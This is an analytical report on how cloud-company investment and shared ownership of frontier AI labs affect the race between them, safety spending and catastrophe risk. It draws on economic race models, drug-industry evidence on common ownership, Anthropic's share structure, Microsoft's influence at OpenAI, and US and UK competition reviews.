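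These results depend on a large prize for arriving first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, warned that the prize may be small, because later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Without a clear advantage from being first, firms have less reason to cut corners. If Andy Jassy of Amazon is right that six to eight labs will soon have models of similar quality, the prize for arriving a month early may be modest. But Anthropic relies on its newest models for revenue, so falling behind is expensive even if getting ahead brings little.

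Askell and her co-authors also doubted that an AI race has a finishing line. It may be an endless contest to stay ahead, in which the leader feels most pressure when the next company is close. An investor that keeps a second lab close behind the leader could prolong that pressure, even if the second lab never takes the lead.

### How close the rivals are, and how much they mind losing

The older model in which firms trade safety for a better chance of winning shows why the gap between labs matters. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) rates each team's safety from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI turns out safe. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

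In the model, e is the "enmity" between teams. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's skill, the leader can work out how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose it leads the next team by a skill gap of Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the other team has to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value to that team of letting the leader win, where e is its enmity toward the leader. The other team therefore overtakes whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can choose safety of at most Δ/e. With a gap of 0.3, a leader facing a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses safety of only 0.3, but it can take every precaution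 if e is 0.3 or lower.

Extra teams raise the danger by narrowing the gap between the best two. If skill levels fall at random and evenly between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/(n + 1) for n teams, or a third for two teams and a quarter for three. With enmity at 1, adding a third team raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 75 percent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded more generally that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

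An investor can change both the gap between the labs and the enmity between them. Money for the second-placed lab narrows the gap, even if the investor takes it from the leader and total spending stays the same. Shared ownership of both labs might reduce the enmity, which is the hope behind theories of common ownership. The model doesn't include time, so it can't show whether AI would arrive earlier, only how much safety the winner would give up.

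### How a prize and a shared danger set the pace

Gan models what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab that puts a larger share of its compute into research gets through this period sooner. But the labs' total compute doubles every six months whatever they do, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the period from 18 months to only about 22.

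Faster development adds to the danger. Gan models the risk of a catastrophe, such as loss of control, as a monthly hazard rate. Part of the hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and part comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The knowledge built up through safety research reduces both parts. A slower lab has more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at each level.

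A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs, but only one lab wins the commercial prize. Each month of head start raises a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 8 percent, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.

The trade-off comes down to what one more month of delay is worth, measured by how much it reduces the total hazard. Labs under a common rule accept another month if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly rate at which they discount future profit. The bar is much higher for a racing lab:

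Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r the discount rate, κ the strength of the contest, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. The term Nr appears because each lab counts only its own part of the danger it creates. With three labs, that part is one third, which raises the hazard reduction needed to justify a month's delay from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The chance to take the prize from the other two labs adds 7.5 points. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as labs under a common rule would require.

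With these numbers, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while the same labs under a common rule take 69 months with a 6 percent chance. The table varies the number of labs and assumes that the danger from the whole field, at a given research share, does not depend on how many labs there are.

| Case in Gan's model | Share of compute in research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
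|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. None of these figures is an estimate. The model shows how far a binding rule would slow three labs if they raced this fast, but it isn't evidence that they would. Evidence on whether real labs have sped up in response to one another has to come from what they have done since 2023.

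The 69-month figure also depends on an extreme response, in which labs under the common rule cut research to almost nothing and wait while their compute and safety knowledge grow. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, its best result is arrival in 30 months with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. When Gan reran the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, labs under a common rule put 0.72 percent of compute into research, which by his formula means arrival in about 48 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, labs never choose the 50 percent research share, however strong the contest. The gap between racing and a common rule therefore depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

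### New compute or a divided pool

Each lab in Gan's model brings its own compute, so his figures don't compare funding several labs with putting the same resources into one. By his formula, three labs that shared the compute of two and still put half of it into research would finish in about 20 months, compared with 27.7 for the two. Most of the speed-up would remain, because in the model it comes from the larger research share and only a little from the extra chips. The 20-month figure is rough, since labs with less compute might not choose the same share.

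*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same pool, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed. The field as a whole moves faster, and a catastrophe is more likely if one of the firms succeeds. Splitting an investor's money among more labs would thus speed up the field even if the total stayed the same.

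In the same model, firms expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, the danger is so great that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025) reaches a similar result for the United States and China, using a model where two rivals choose when to deploy.

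Cloud companies often give existing labs more money as well as helping new ones to compete. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, more resources per firm always bring arrival forward, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number. Below it, extra resources can make the result safer, because a firm that values its future uses some of them for precautions. Above it, they make the result more dangerous. Google's $10 billion payment to Anthropic in April 2026 could therefore have been good or bad for safety, depending partly on how many serious competitors Anthropic had.

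Nobody knows whether the industry is above or below that number. The answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much firms value their survival, and neither can be measured directly.

Gan's result also depends on how he assumes danger changes as labs are added. His main case holds the field's total danger constant, so each lab's share shrinks as the number of labs grows, and each feels less responsible. In an alternative version, each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Competitive pressure then peaks at three labs and declines slightly after that, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's total value. With more than three labs, they can therefore put a smaller share of their compute into research and arrive later. Total danger still rises in every case he calculated, up to five labs, so a fourth funded lab could make the field riskier without making it faster.

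Vipra and Korinek reached a compatible view with a different argument. They argued that competition pushes firms to release products quickly and spend less on safety research, so a concentrated market may allow producers to give safety more weight. But they also warned that concentration raises prices, reduces supply and risks letting companies capture their regulators. Funding fewer labs is therefore not necessarily better overall, even if it is better for safety.

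### Whether one lab's restraint spreads

Investors sometimes defend a stake in a lab by saying it is more careful than its rivals. If a careful lab's restraint makes the others slow down, funding it could make the race less intense.

Gan found that restraint by one lab reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. When one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Two smaller cuts achieved 28 and 30 percent of the reduction from a common rule of the same size. If one lab cuts to 10 percent, the others fall to 46 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three were bound.

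If one lab slows down, the others might even speed up. Gan shows that after a small slowdown, rivals slow down too when the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and speed up when it is small. His baseline numbers lie exactly on the boundary, where rivals don't react to a small change. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors were more hopeful. In their model, when a firm credibly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

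The two models differ on how strongly rivals react, but both assume that a lab chooses its course only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge in this model advances at a constant rate, slower than a firm at full speed. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it can grow as the gap widens. A firm can race at full speed or pace itself by moving no faster than safety knowledge allows.

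Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous racing is and how fast profits grow with capability. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger of racing as the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it actually is. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 as its own capability rises and fall at a rate of 1 as its rival's rises, and safety moves at half of full speed. The firms then can't sustain pacing if the danger is below 0.5. If it is above 1, racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

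When the danger is between 0.5 and 1, the same firms with the same profits can end up either racing or pacing. Both would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculated an example with the danger at 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. Slowing down until the rival catches up gives the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, while racing at once gives 0.3448. The leader benefits from slowing down only if it expects the rival to respond by slowing down too.

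This explains part of the disagreement between the models. Funding a careful lab is useful when its rivals watch it and are willing to reciprocate, because the lab can then calm the race. If the rivals will race whatever it does, the lab either gives up its lead or joins in. Anthropic's stated position, that it will slow down only if the industry does, makes sense when rivals might do either.

### Whether it helps to see what rivals are doing

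The models differ most on the effect of information about rivals. *Racing to the precipice* finds, surprisingly, that the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A leading team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut back on safety, while one that doesn't know may keep a margin of safety.

Fudenberg and Koh found nearly the opposite. They assumed that a firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed delay and that its rival can't see them until then. During the delay, a firm can abandon pacing and build a lead before its rival notices. If safety advances at half the full speed of capabilities and the delay is six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed progress. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore holds only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who work inside a lab and report on its unreleased models would help by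 shortening the delay.

The results differ because firms can respond to each other in only one of the models. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its level of safety once, so knowing about a rival can only frighten it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to cheating, so the chance of discovery discourages it. Real labs release models every few months and adjust to one another, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

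Transparency can also do harm when firms can react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each permanently stop development. If each sees immediately when the other stops, development can't go beyond the point where the danger outweighs the profit from one more step. If they find out very slowly, both may race until a disaster happens. But when each firm is only moderately sure that the other is rational, finding out somewhat faster can make things worse. Each loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither may stop first.

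Gan considers a much stronger kind of openness, in which labs publish every capability finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research advances the whole field, so each lab takes full account of the danger and slows to the pace it would keep under a common rule. Gan notes that this is far from practice, because labs publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing everything immediately would also inform foreign competitors.

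The main results in *Racing to Ruin* cover two firms, so they don't directly show what a third funded lab would do. Fudenberg and Koh note that the limit on how far development goes can be extended to more firms. In their leading example, profits are shares of a prize, so with n firms at the same level, the proportional gain from moving slightly ahead is 1 − 1/n of its maximum, or half with two firms, two thirds with three and five sixths with six. If the danger rises as development goes on, each additional firm pushes the stopping point further out, but by less than the one before. By this reckoning, funding a first rival to a lone leader would do far more to start a race than funding a sixth lab.

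## When a shared owner slows its companies down

The race models so far assume that each lab counts only its own gains. But when one lab takes a prize from another, an investor that owns part of both shares in the loss as well as the gain. It therefore gains less from a win by either lab than it would if it owned only the winner, so it has less reason to pay for speed. This is the strongest argument that hedging across rival labs slows a race.

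Economists developed the argument for ordinary industries. In common ownership, one investor holds shares in several competing firms. In cross-ownership, one competitor owns part of another, as Google does with Anthropic. Either kind of stake can be passive, meaning that the owner shares in the profits but has no votes or board seat.

### A weight on the rival's profit

In the standard version, a firm's managers maximise

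own profit + λ × rivals' profit.

If λ is 0, the firm competes as hard as it can. If λ is 1, its managers value a dollar of a rival's profit as much as a dollar of their own firm's, as they would after a full merger. *The competitive effects of partial equity interests and joint ventures* (Reynolds and Snapp, 1986) was among the first papers to show that partial stakes can soften competition.

λ, the weight that firm A puts on rival B, depends on who controls A as well as on who owns it. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) separates a shareholder's financial interest from its control, and *Common ownership, market power, and innovation* (Vives, 2019) gives the resulting formula. λ is one sum divided by another. The first sum adds up each shareholder's control of A times its share of B, and the second adds up each shareholder's control of A times its share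 of A.

Suppose two people each run a firm, and each owns 86.6 percent of their own firm and 13.4 percent of the other. If the smaller holdings bring no control, each firm gives the other's profit 0.15 times the weight it gives its own. If control is proportional to shares, the weight is 0.30. If instead the firms own 13.4 percent of each other without control, the weight is 0.13.

### One owner of every lab

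Gan's race model contains no shareholdings, but it shows what would happen if one company owned and controlled all three labs. One of its labs would win the commercial prize at any speed, so hurrying would not help the company win. If a catastrophe happened at any lab, the company would lose the value of all three. It would therefore maximise the labs' combined payoff by choosing the same slow pace as under the common rule.

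A real owner might do better than the common rule, because it could close two labs or pool their research. But the labs' combined payoff leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would hurt, so the owner would slow down only as far as its own losses justified.

The model can also include a partial weight. If every lab puts a weight of λ on each rival's payoff, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard by at least

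[Nr + κ(N − 1)π(1 − λ)] / [1 + λ(N − 1)].

As before, N is the number of labs, r the discount rate, κ the strength of the contest and π the prize's share of the industry's value. A higher λ makes the numerator smaller, because taking the prize is worth less to a lab that cares about its rivals' profits. It also makes the denominator larger, because a catastrophe would destroy those profits too. The formula matches Gan's case of racing labs when λ is 0 and the common rule when λ is 1. The middle rows below are estimates interpolated between cases Gan published.

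| Weight on each rival (λ) | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Share of compute in research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 0.134 | 5.7 points | About 15% | About 25 | About 58% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 points | About 2% | About 40 | About 28% |
| 1 | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Even a small weight on other labs' interests slows the labs a good deal, because in this model a lab can cut its research sharply and lose only a few months. But the table assumes that every lab gives weight to every other lab's interests, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do not all own stakes in one another.

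### Google's stake works in one direction

Suppose Google's DeepMind and Anthropic compete for a prize worth 100. Without a stake in Anthropic, Google would gain 100 by winning. But Google held 13.4 percent of Anthropic after the November 2026 listing, so it gets 13.4 even if Anthropic wins, and winning adds only 86.6. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so it still gains 100 by winning.

| Winner | Google receives | Anthropic receives |
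|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 100 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 13.4 | 100 |
| Gain from winning | 86.6 | 100 |

The example leaves out what Anthropic pays Google for computing. It also assumes that the prize is worth the same to both companies. If a DeepMind win were worth 300 to Google because it also protected the search business, the stake would cut Google's gain by less than 5 percent, from 300 to 286.6.

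In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, this difference belongs in the enmity term, which measures how much a team minds a rival's safe AI winning. If commercial rivalry were the only source of enmity, the stake would lower Google's enmity from 1 to 0.866 and leave Anthropic's at 1. The leader's maximum safety in the model is the gap between the two teams divided by the other team's enmity. With a gap of 0.3 and Anthropic ahead, Anthropic could raise its safety from 0.30 to 0.35 without giving Google a reason to cut corners and overtake it. With Google ahead, safety would stay at 0.30 because Anthropic's enmity would still be 1.

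Google's stake therefore makes Anthropic safer only when Google is behind. If the two teams' skills are random, as in the earlier calculation, the stake lowers the average chance of disaster from 67 to 64 percent. If each company held 13.4 percent of the other, the chance would drop to 62 percent. Some enmity has nothing to do with money, such as researchers' pride or a belief that the other company is reckless, and buying shares would not remove it.

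Gan's model gives a similarly modest result when only Google holds a stake. If OpenAI is the third lab, and it and Anthropic keep half their compute in research, Google does best by putting about a fifth of its own into research, and would finish about five months after the others. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 72 percent, a much smaller drop than if all three labs put the same weight on each other.

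When one firm owns part of a rival, the owner may slow down while the rival speeds up. *Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation* (Shelegia and Spiegel, 2023) models two firms that invest in an innovation and then compete on price. Each investment either succeeds or fails, and a firm makes money from its own sales only if it succeeds and the other fails. A firm that owns part of its rival invests less, because its own success would wipe out profits in which it has a share. It is also less willing to undercut the rival when only the rival succeeds, so the rival can charge more and therefore invests more.

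Suppose that each firm would have a one in three chance of success if neither owned a stake in the other, and that customers buy the same amount at either price. If one firm then buys 13.4 percent of the other, the buyer's chance of success falls from 33 to 25 percent, while the other firm's rises from 33 to 43 percent. The chance that at least one of them succeeds rises slightly, from about 56 to 57 percent.

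In this example, Google's stake would slow DeepMind, speed up Anthropic and bring the innovation slightly sooner. Shelegia and Spiegel found that when two firms hold equal, fairly small stakes in each other, combined investment rises if one buys a little more of the other. It falls if the stakes are so large that a sole innovator already charges the monopoly price, because a further purchase can't raise the price. How much of this applies to AI depends on whether Google would avoid undercutting Claude's prices. If it wouldn't, Anthropic has less reason to speed up, and the main remaining effect is that Google slows DeepMind.

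### Amazon's two outside stakes

Amazon owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI but runs neither. If Anthropic won a prize of 100, Amazon's 14.6 percent stake would give it 14.6. If OpenAI won, Amazon would get about 1.8 from the stake it bought with its first payment, or about 6 if it paid everything it promised at the February 2026 price. Amazon would therefore get about 12.8 more if Anthropic won than if OpenAI did, or 8.6 more with the larger OpenAI stake. Its reason to pay Anthropic to get ahead of OpenAI is 12 to 41 percent weaker than if it owned no part of OpenAI.

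Anthropic and OpenAI still each gain 100 from beating the other, because neither owns part of its rival. Amazon's stakes can change how much money Amazon offers them, but not how much either lab wants to win. Google, however, can act on its weaker incentive by slowing DeepMind.

Amazon's stakes also cover only part of the field. If Anthropic took the prize from DeepMind, Amazon would gain the full 14.6, because it owns no part of Google. Amazon would do best if its two labs competed less with each other and harder against Google. A shared owner could therefore reduce the rivalry between its own companies while the race as a whole went on. An owner of every lab would have no outside rival to beat.

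Amazon's own Nova models are more like the Google case, because Amazon decides how hard to push them and already benefits if Anthropic beats them. With the same prize of 100, Amazon's gain from a Nova win over Anthropic would be 85.4.

### Evidence from drug start-ups

The closest real test of these ideas comes from the drug industry. In *Common ownership and innovation efficiency*, Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied more than 1,000 projects in the first phase of human trials, at nearly 500 drug start-ups backed by 764 venture capital firms. An earlier draft of the paper reported that 39 percent of the start-ups shared a venture investor with a close competitor.

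The researchers looked at what happened to start-ups after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug. Those that shared an investor with the competitor were less likely than other start-ups to advance their own projects and to receive venture funding. The shared investors held projects back, withheld money and sent the lagging companies in other directions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, investors could still profit from a lagging company by moving it to projects that didn't overlap.

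Li and colleagues found two likely motives. The effects were stronger where research cost more, which fits an investor that wants to avoid paying twice for the same work. They were also stronger where the technologies were more alike and competition was already weaker, which fits an investor that wants more market power for the surviving project. The researchers concluded that shared ownership probably made innovation more efficient but also had drawbacks for society. In the earlier draft, they stressed that the anticompetitive effects were narrow, appearing only in markets with few competitors and where investors held larger stakes, among other limits.

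Frontier AI looks like a market where these effects should be strong, because few labs compete, research is very expensive, and the labs' methods overlap. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, slowing a trailing lab would also widen the gap that protects a careful leader.

There is less evidence about how shared ownership affects the leader. An investor that withholds money from the laggard can give it to the more promising company, which may then speed up. Shared ownership could therefore widen the leader's lead without delaying the first drug or the first powerful AI system, and could even make either arrive sooner.

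Venture investors also have more power over a small drug company than a hyperscaler now has over Anthropic. A start-up in early trials often has no product to sell and needs its investors to pay for the next stage, whereas Anthropic has a large cash reserve and doesn't need that. The drug results better fit Anthropic in 2023, when it still depended on a few large backers, or a new lab that depends on one hyperscaler today.

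### When shared owners speed research up

A shared owner can have a reason to want its companies to do more research. Some of what one firm learns reaches its rivals through published work, departing staff or products they can study. Economists call this a spillover. A firm that cares only about its own profit ignores the help it gives its rivals, but an owner of both firms takes it into account.

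*Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) examines several identical firms whose research lowers their own production costs and partly lowers their rivals' costs. When these spillovers are low, more shared ownership reduces both research and output. When they are intermediate, it raises research but reduces output, and when they are high enough, it raises both.

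Shared ownership has two opposing effects on research in this model. It makes firms compete less for customers, so each sells less and gains less from cheaper production. It also multiplies the value of research, at a given level of output, by 1 + λβ(n − 1), where n is the number of firms and β is the share of each firm's research that helps a rival as if the rival had done it. With three firms, λ at 0.134 and β at 0.45, within the average range of 0.4 to 0.5 that Vives cites, research is worth about 12 percent more. Vives predicts that shared ownership goes with more research where spillovers are high and concentration is low. Frontier AI probably meets the first condition but not the second.

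The evidence outside the drug industry is mixed. A 2021 paper by Antón and co-authors, as summarised by Shelegia and Spiegel, studied listed US companies and weighted their patents by citations. Companies with more common ownership had fewer patents where products were close substitutes, and more where spillovers of ideas were relatively large. AI labs have both features, since their models do many of the same jobs and their ideas spread quickly. Shelegia and Spiegel also describe a paper by Lewellen and Lowry on mergers between financial institutions, which raised common ownership substantially and for a long time. Lewellen and Lowry found no evidence that research spending changed.

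Grennan and Lowry (2024), in *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, argue that shared investors can foster collaboration and speed up technology. Their forecast is about start-ups in general, so it is little help in judging whether the same investors would slow rivals whose work overlaps.

In most industries, extra research would count in favour of shared ownership. Vives cites an estimate that the best level of research for society is two to three times what firms do. In an AI race with a shared risk of catastrophe, faster capability research could do harm instead. What a lab learns about safety can help its rivals too, so a shared owner also has a reason to want more safety research. The effect on the danger depends on which kind of research grows more.

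Most of the pressure in Gan's baseline comes from the prize for arriving first, which the cost-cutting model doesn't include. A shared owner that cares mainly about the prize would want its labs to slow their race against each other, while one that cares mainly about shared knowledge would want them to do more research and exchange the results.

### How much of the effect needs control

A shared owner can slow a rival lab only if it influences that lab's managers. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, points to an "unsettled state of knowledge about how ownership translates into control". The predicted effect depends heavily on how much control ownership is assumed to give.

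If Google's 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic carried control in proportion to its size, and one other shareholder owned the rest, then by Salop and O'Brien's approach Anthropic would put a weight of 0.17 on DeepMind's profit, compared with 1 on its own. If 20 equal shareholders owned the rest instead, the weight would rise to 2.4, and Anthropic's managers would care more about a dollar earned by DeepMind than one earned by Anthropic. If the same stake carried no control, the weight would be 0.

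The result of 2.4 is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that control always follows shares so simply. Vives reports an estimate, based on that assumption, that the average weight among the 1,500 largest US companies rose from about 0.35 in 1985 to 0.70 in 2015. If managers behaved this way, large funds that hold shares in most big companies would already have weakened competition across the economy. Early studies found signs of this among airlines and banks, but other economists have disputed those findings.

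Shared owners may be able to slow their companies down without giving orders. Vives cites a finding by Antón and co-authors that in industries with more common ownership, managers' personal wealth depended less on their firm's performance. A manager who gains less from beating rivals has less reason to try to beat them. But the owners still need some say over pay, or the managers need to know what the owners want and have a reason to care.

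In its 2017 review of the merger between the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, the European Commission argued that large common shareholdings probably weaken competition in innovation. According to Shelegia and Spiegel, the Commission did not formally base its decision on that argument.

A shared owner could slow a rival lab if it could replace directors, influence managers' pay or refuse money the lab couldn't get elsewhere. It would also need stakes in enough of the field to keep a lab outside its holdings from taking the lead. Google can slow DeepMind without any of this because it runs DeepMind, and its passive stake in Anthropic gives it a modest reason to do so. A hyperscaler that doesn't control Anthropic can still decline to invest again. That threat is weak after the listing because Anthropic can raise money from the public. Refusing to supply chips would hurt Anthropic more, but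 the hyperscaler would lose the sale.

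## How much say the cloud investors have over the labs

Google and Amazon are Anthropic's largest corporate shareholders, but neither can vote on who runs the company. Microsoft owns a larger share of OpenAI than either of them owns of Anthropic. It can't appoint a director, but OpenAI has needed its consent for some major decisions. An owner without votes can still pressure a lab through contracts, private requests and threats to go elsewhere.

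### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, funds and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% on ordinary matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% on ordinary matters | No |
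| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares, which carry no votes, belong mainly to what the company calls "strategic business partners". Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, still lets holders of a non-voting class vote on charter changes that would damage that class's rights. This narrow exception lets them block such changes but gives them no control over the pace of research.

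Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Google can't vote its shares on ordinary matters, but if it sold its whole stake this way, the buyers would together get roughly 8 percent of the votes on those matters, based on the share counts after the listing.

The founders' 50.1 percent does not shrink when Anthropic issues more shares. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and if they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The arrangement starts to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, and ends 450 days later. Class A holders would then decide ordinary matters, but the trust would still choose most directors, and Google and Amazon would still have no votes.

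The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under proxies they can't revoke. None of these powers belongs to a cloud company.

Amazon has no board seat and no board observer (someone who attends meetings without voting), according to NDTV Profit. Google also had neither, according to court disclosures from early 2025 cited by Allocations, a company that markets services to private investors.

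Competition law gives the cloud companies reasons to accept such weak terms. US law bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, and Google and Amazon both compete with Anthropic. It also generally lets companies buy non-voting shares without an advance merger filing. Anthropic benefits too, because it gets the money without giving a competitor a say.

The published contracts don't fully settle how much say the investors have. Anthropic filed its investors' rights agreement and several financing agreements with Amazon and Google, but blacked out large parts of the commercial terms. Rijo lists the missing items as prices, revenue targets, capacity units and conversion prices. These terms can push a lab to grow, but they don't let an investor choose the lab's managers. In the standard model of common ownership, if Google had a stake in Anthropic but no control,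 Anthropic's managers would have no reason to protect DeepMind's profits. Google's stake looks very close to that case.

### Microsoft's position at OpenAI

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came from contracts, computing power and the ability to hire OpenAI's staff. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft had no seat on that board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal.

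Microsoft had a great deal of influence for an investor without a vote, but that influence depended on the staff wanting the same thing. An investor trying to make a lab slow down would have found it much harder to get 700 employees to threaten to resign.

After Altman's return, Microsoft received an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities in several countries were examining the partnership. It still had power through its contracts with OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise its commercial business, and the two negotiated for months before signing a preliminary agreement in September and a final one in October.

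The October 2025 agreement left the non-profit OpenAI Foundation with the right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, so Microsoft's stake came without a board seat. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also kept access to some of OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until a panel of independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, whichever came first.

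Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing business before other suppliers. The agreement kept OpenAI's programming interface, through which other companies build on its models, exclusive to Microsoft's cloud until the panel's confirmation. That exclusivity had ended by the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon's Bedrock added GPT-6 Astra. Over seven years Microsoft went from near-exclusive partner to large shareholder with a valuable licence. It can still benefit from almost everything OpenAI builds, but has less say over what OpenAI builds or when.

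### What the US staff study found in the contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had legal power to demand the companies' unpublished documents. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to explain three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The findings are the staff's own, and the staff took no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

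The contracts gave the cloud companies "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights", though "to varying degrees", according to FTC staff quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). A consultation right requires a lab to talk to the investor before it acts but leaves the decision to the lab. An exclusivity right can restrict which other companies the lab works with. According to the FTC, multiple partnerships contained conditions or restrictions on the lab's dealings with other cloud providers or companies.

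Anthropic's share classes don't show all of an investor's influence. An investor with no votes may still hear about a decision early enough to object, and may already have limited the lab's alternatives through an exclusivity agreement. Exclusivity helps the investor sell more cloud services, but it gives the investor little reason or power to make the lab develop AI more slowly.

The study covered contracts as they stood before 2025, when the three partnerships involved a little over $20 billion of investment. Anthropic and OpenAI have since found more suppliers and funding, so some of these restrictions have probably weakened.

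### Five decisions by the UK competition authority

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews UK mergers, has examined the investors' influence more directly than any other regulator. Under British law, a deal can count as a merger even if the buyer gets much less than half the shares, as long as it gains "material influence", the ability to affect the other company's commercial policy without dictating it. The next level is de facto control, where the buyer decides policy in practice, and the highest is a controlling interest.

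The deal must also be large enough. In 2024, either the target had to have more than £70 million in annual UK sales, or the two companies together had to supply at least a quarter of some product in the UK and the deal had to increase their share.

| Deal | Decision | A merger the CMA could review? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No | No material influence |
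| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes, and cleared | Inflection was too weak for its loss to harm competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No | Too little UK business |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No | Influence since 2019 had not become control |

The Mistral case was simple. The CMA found that neither Microsoft's tiny investment nor its supply and distribution agreements gave it material influence.

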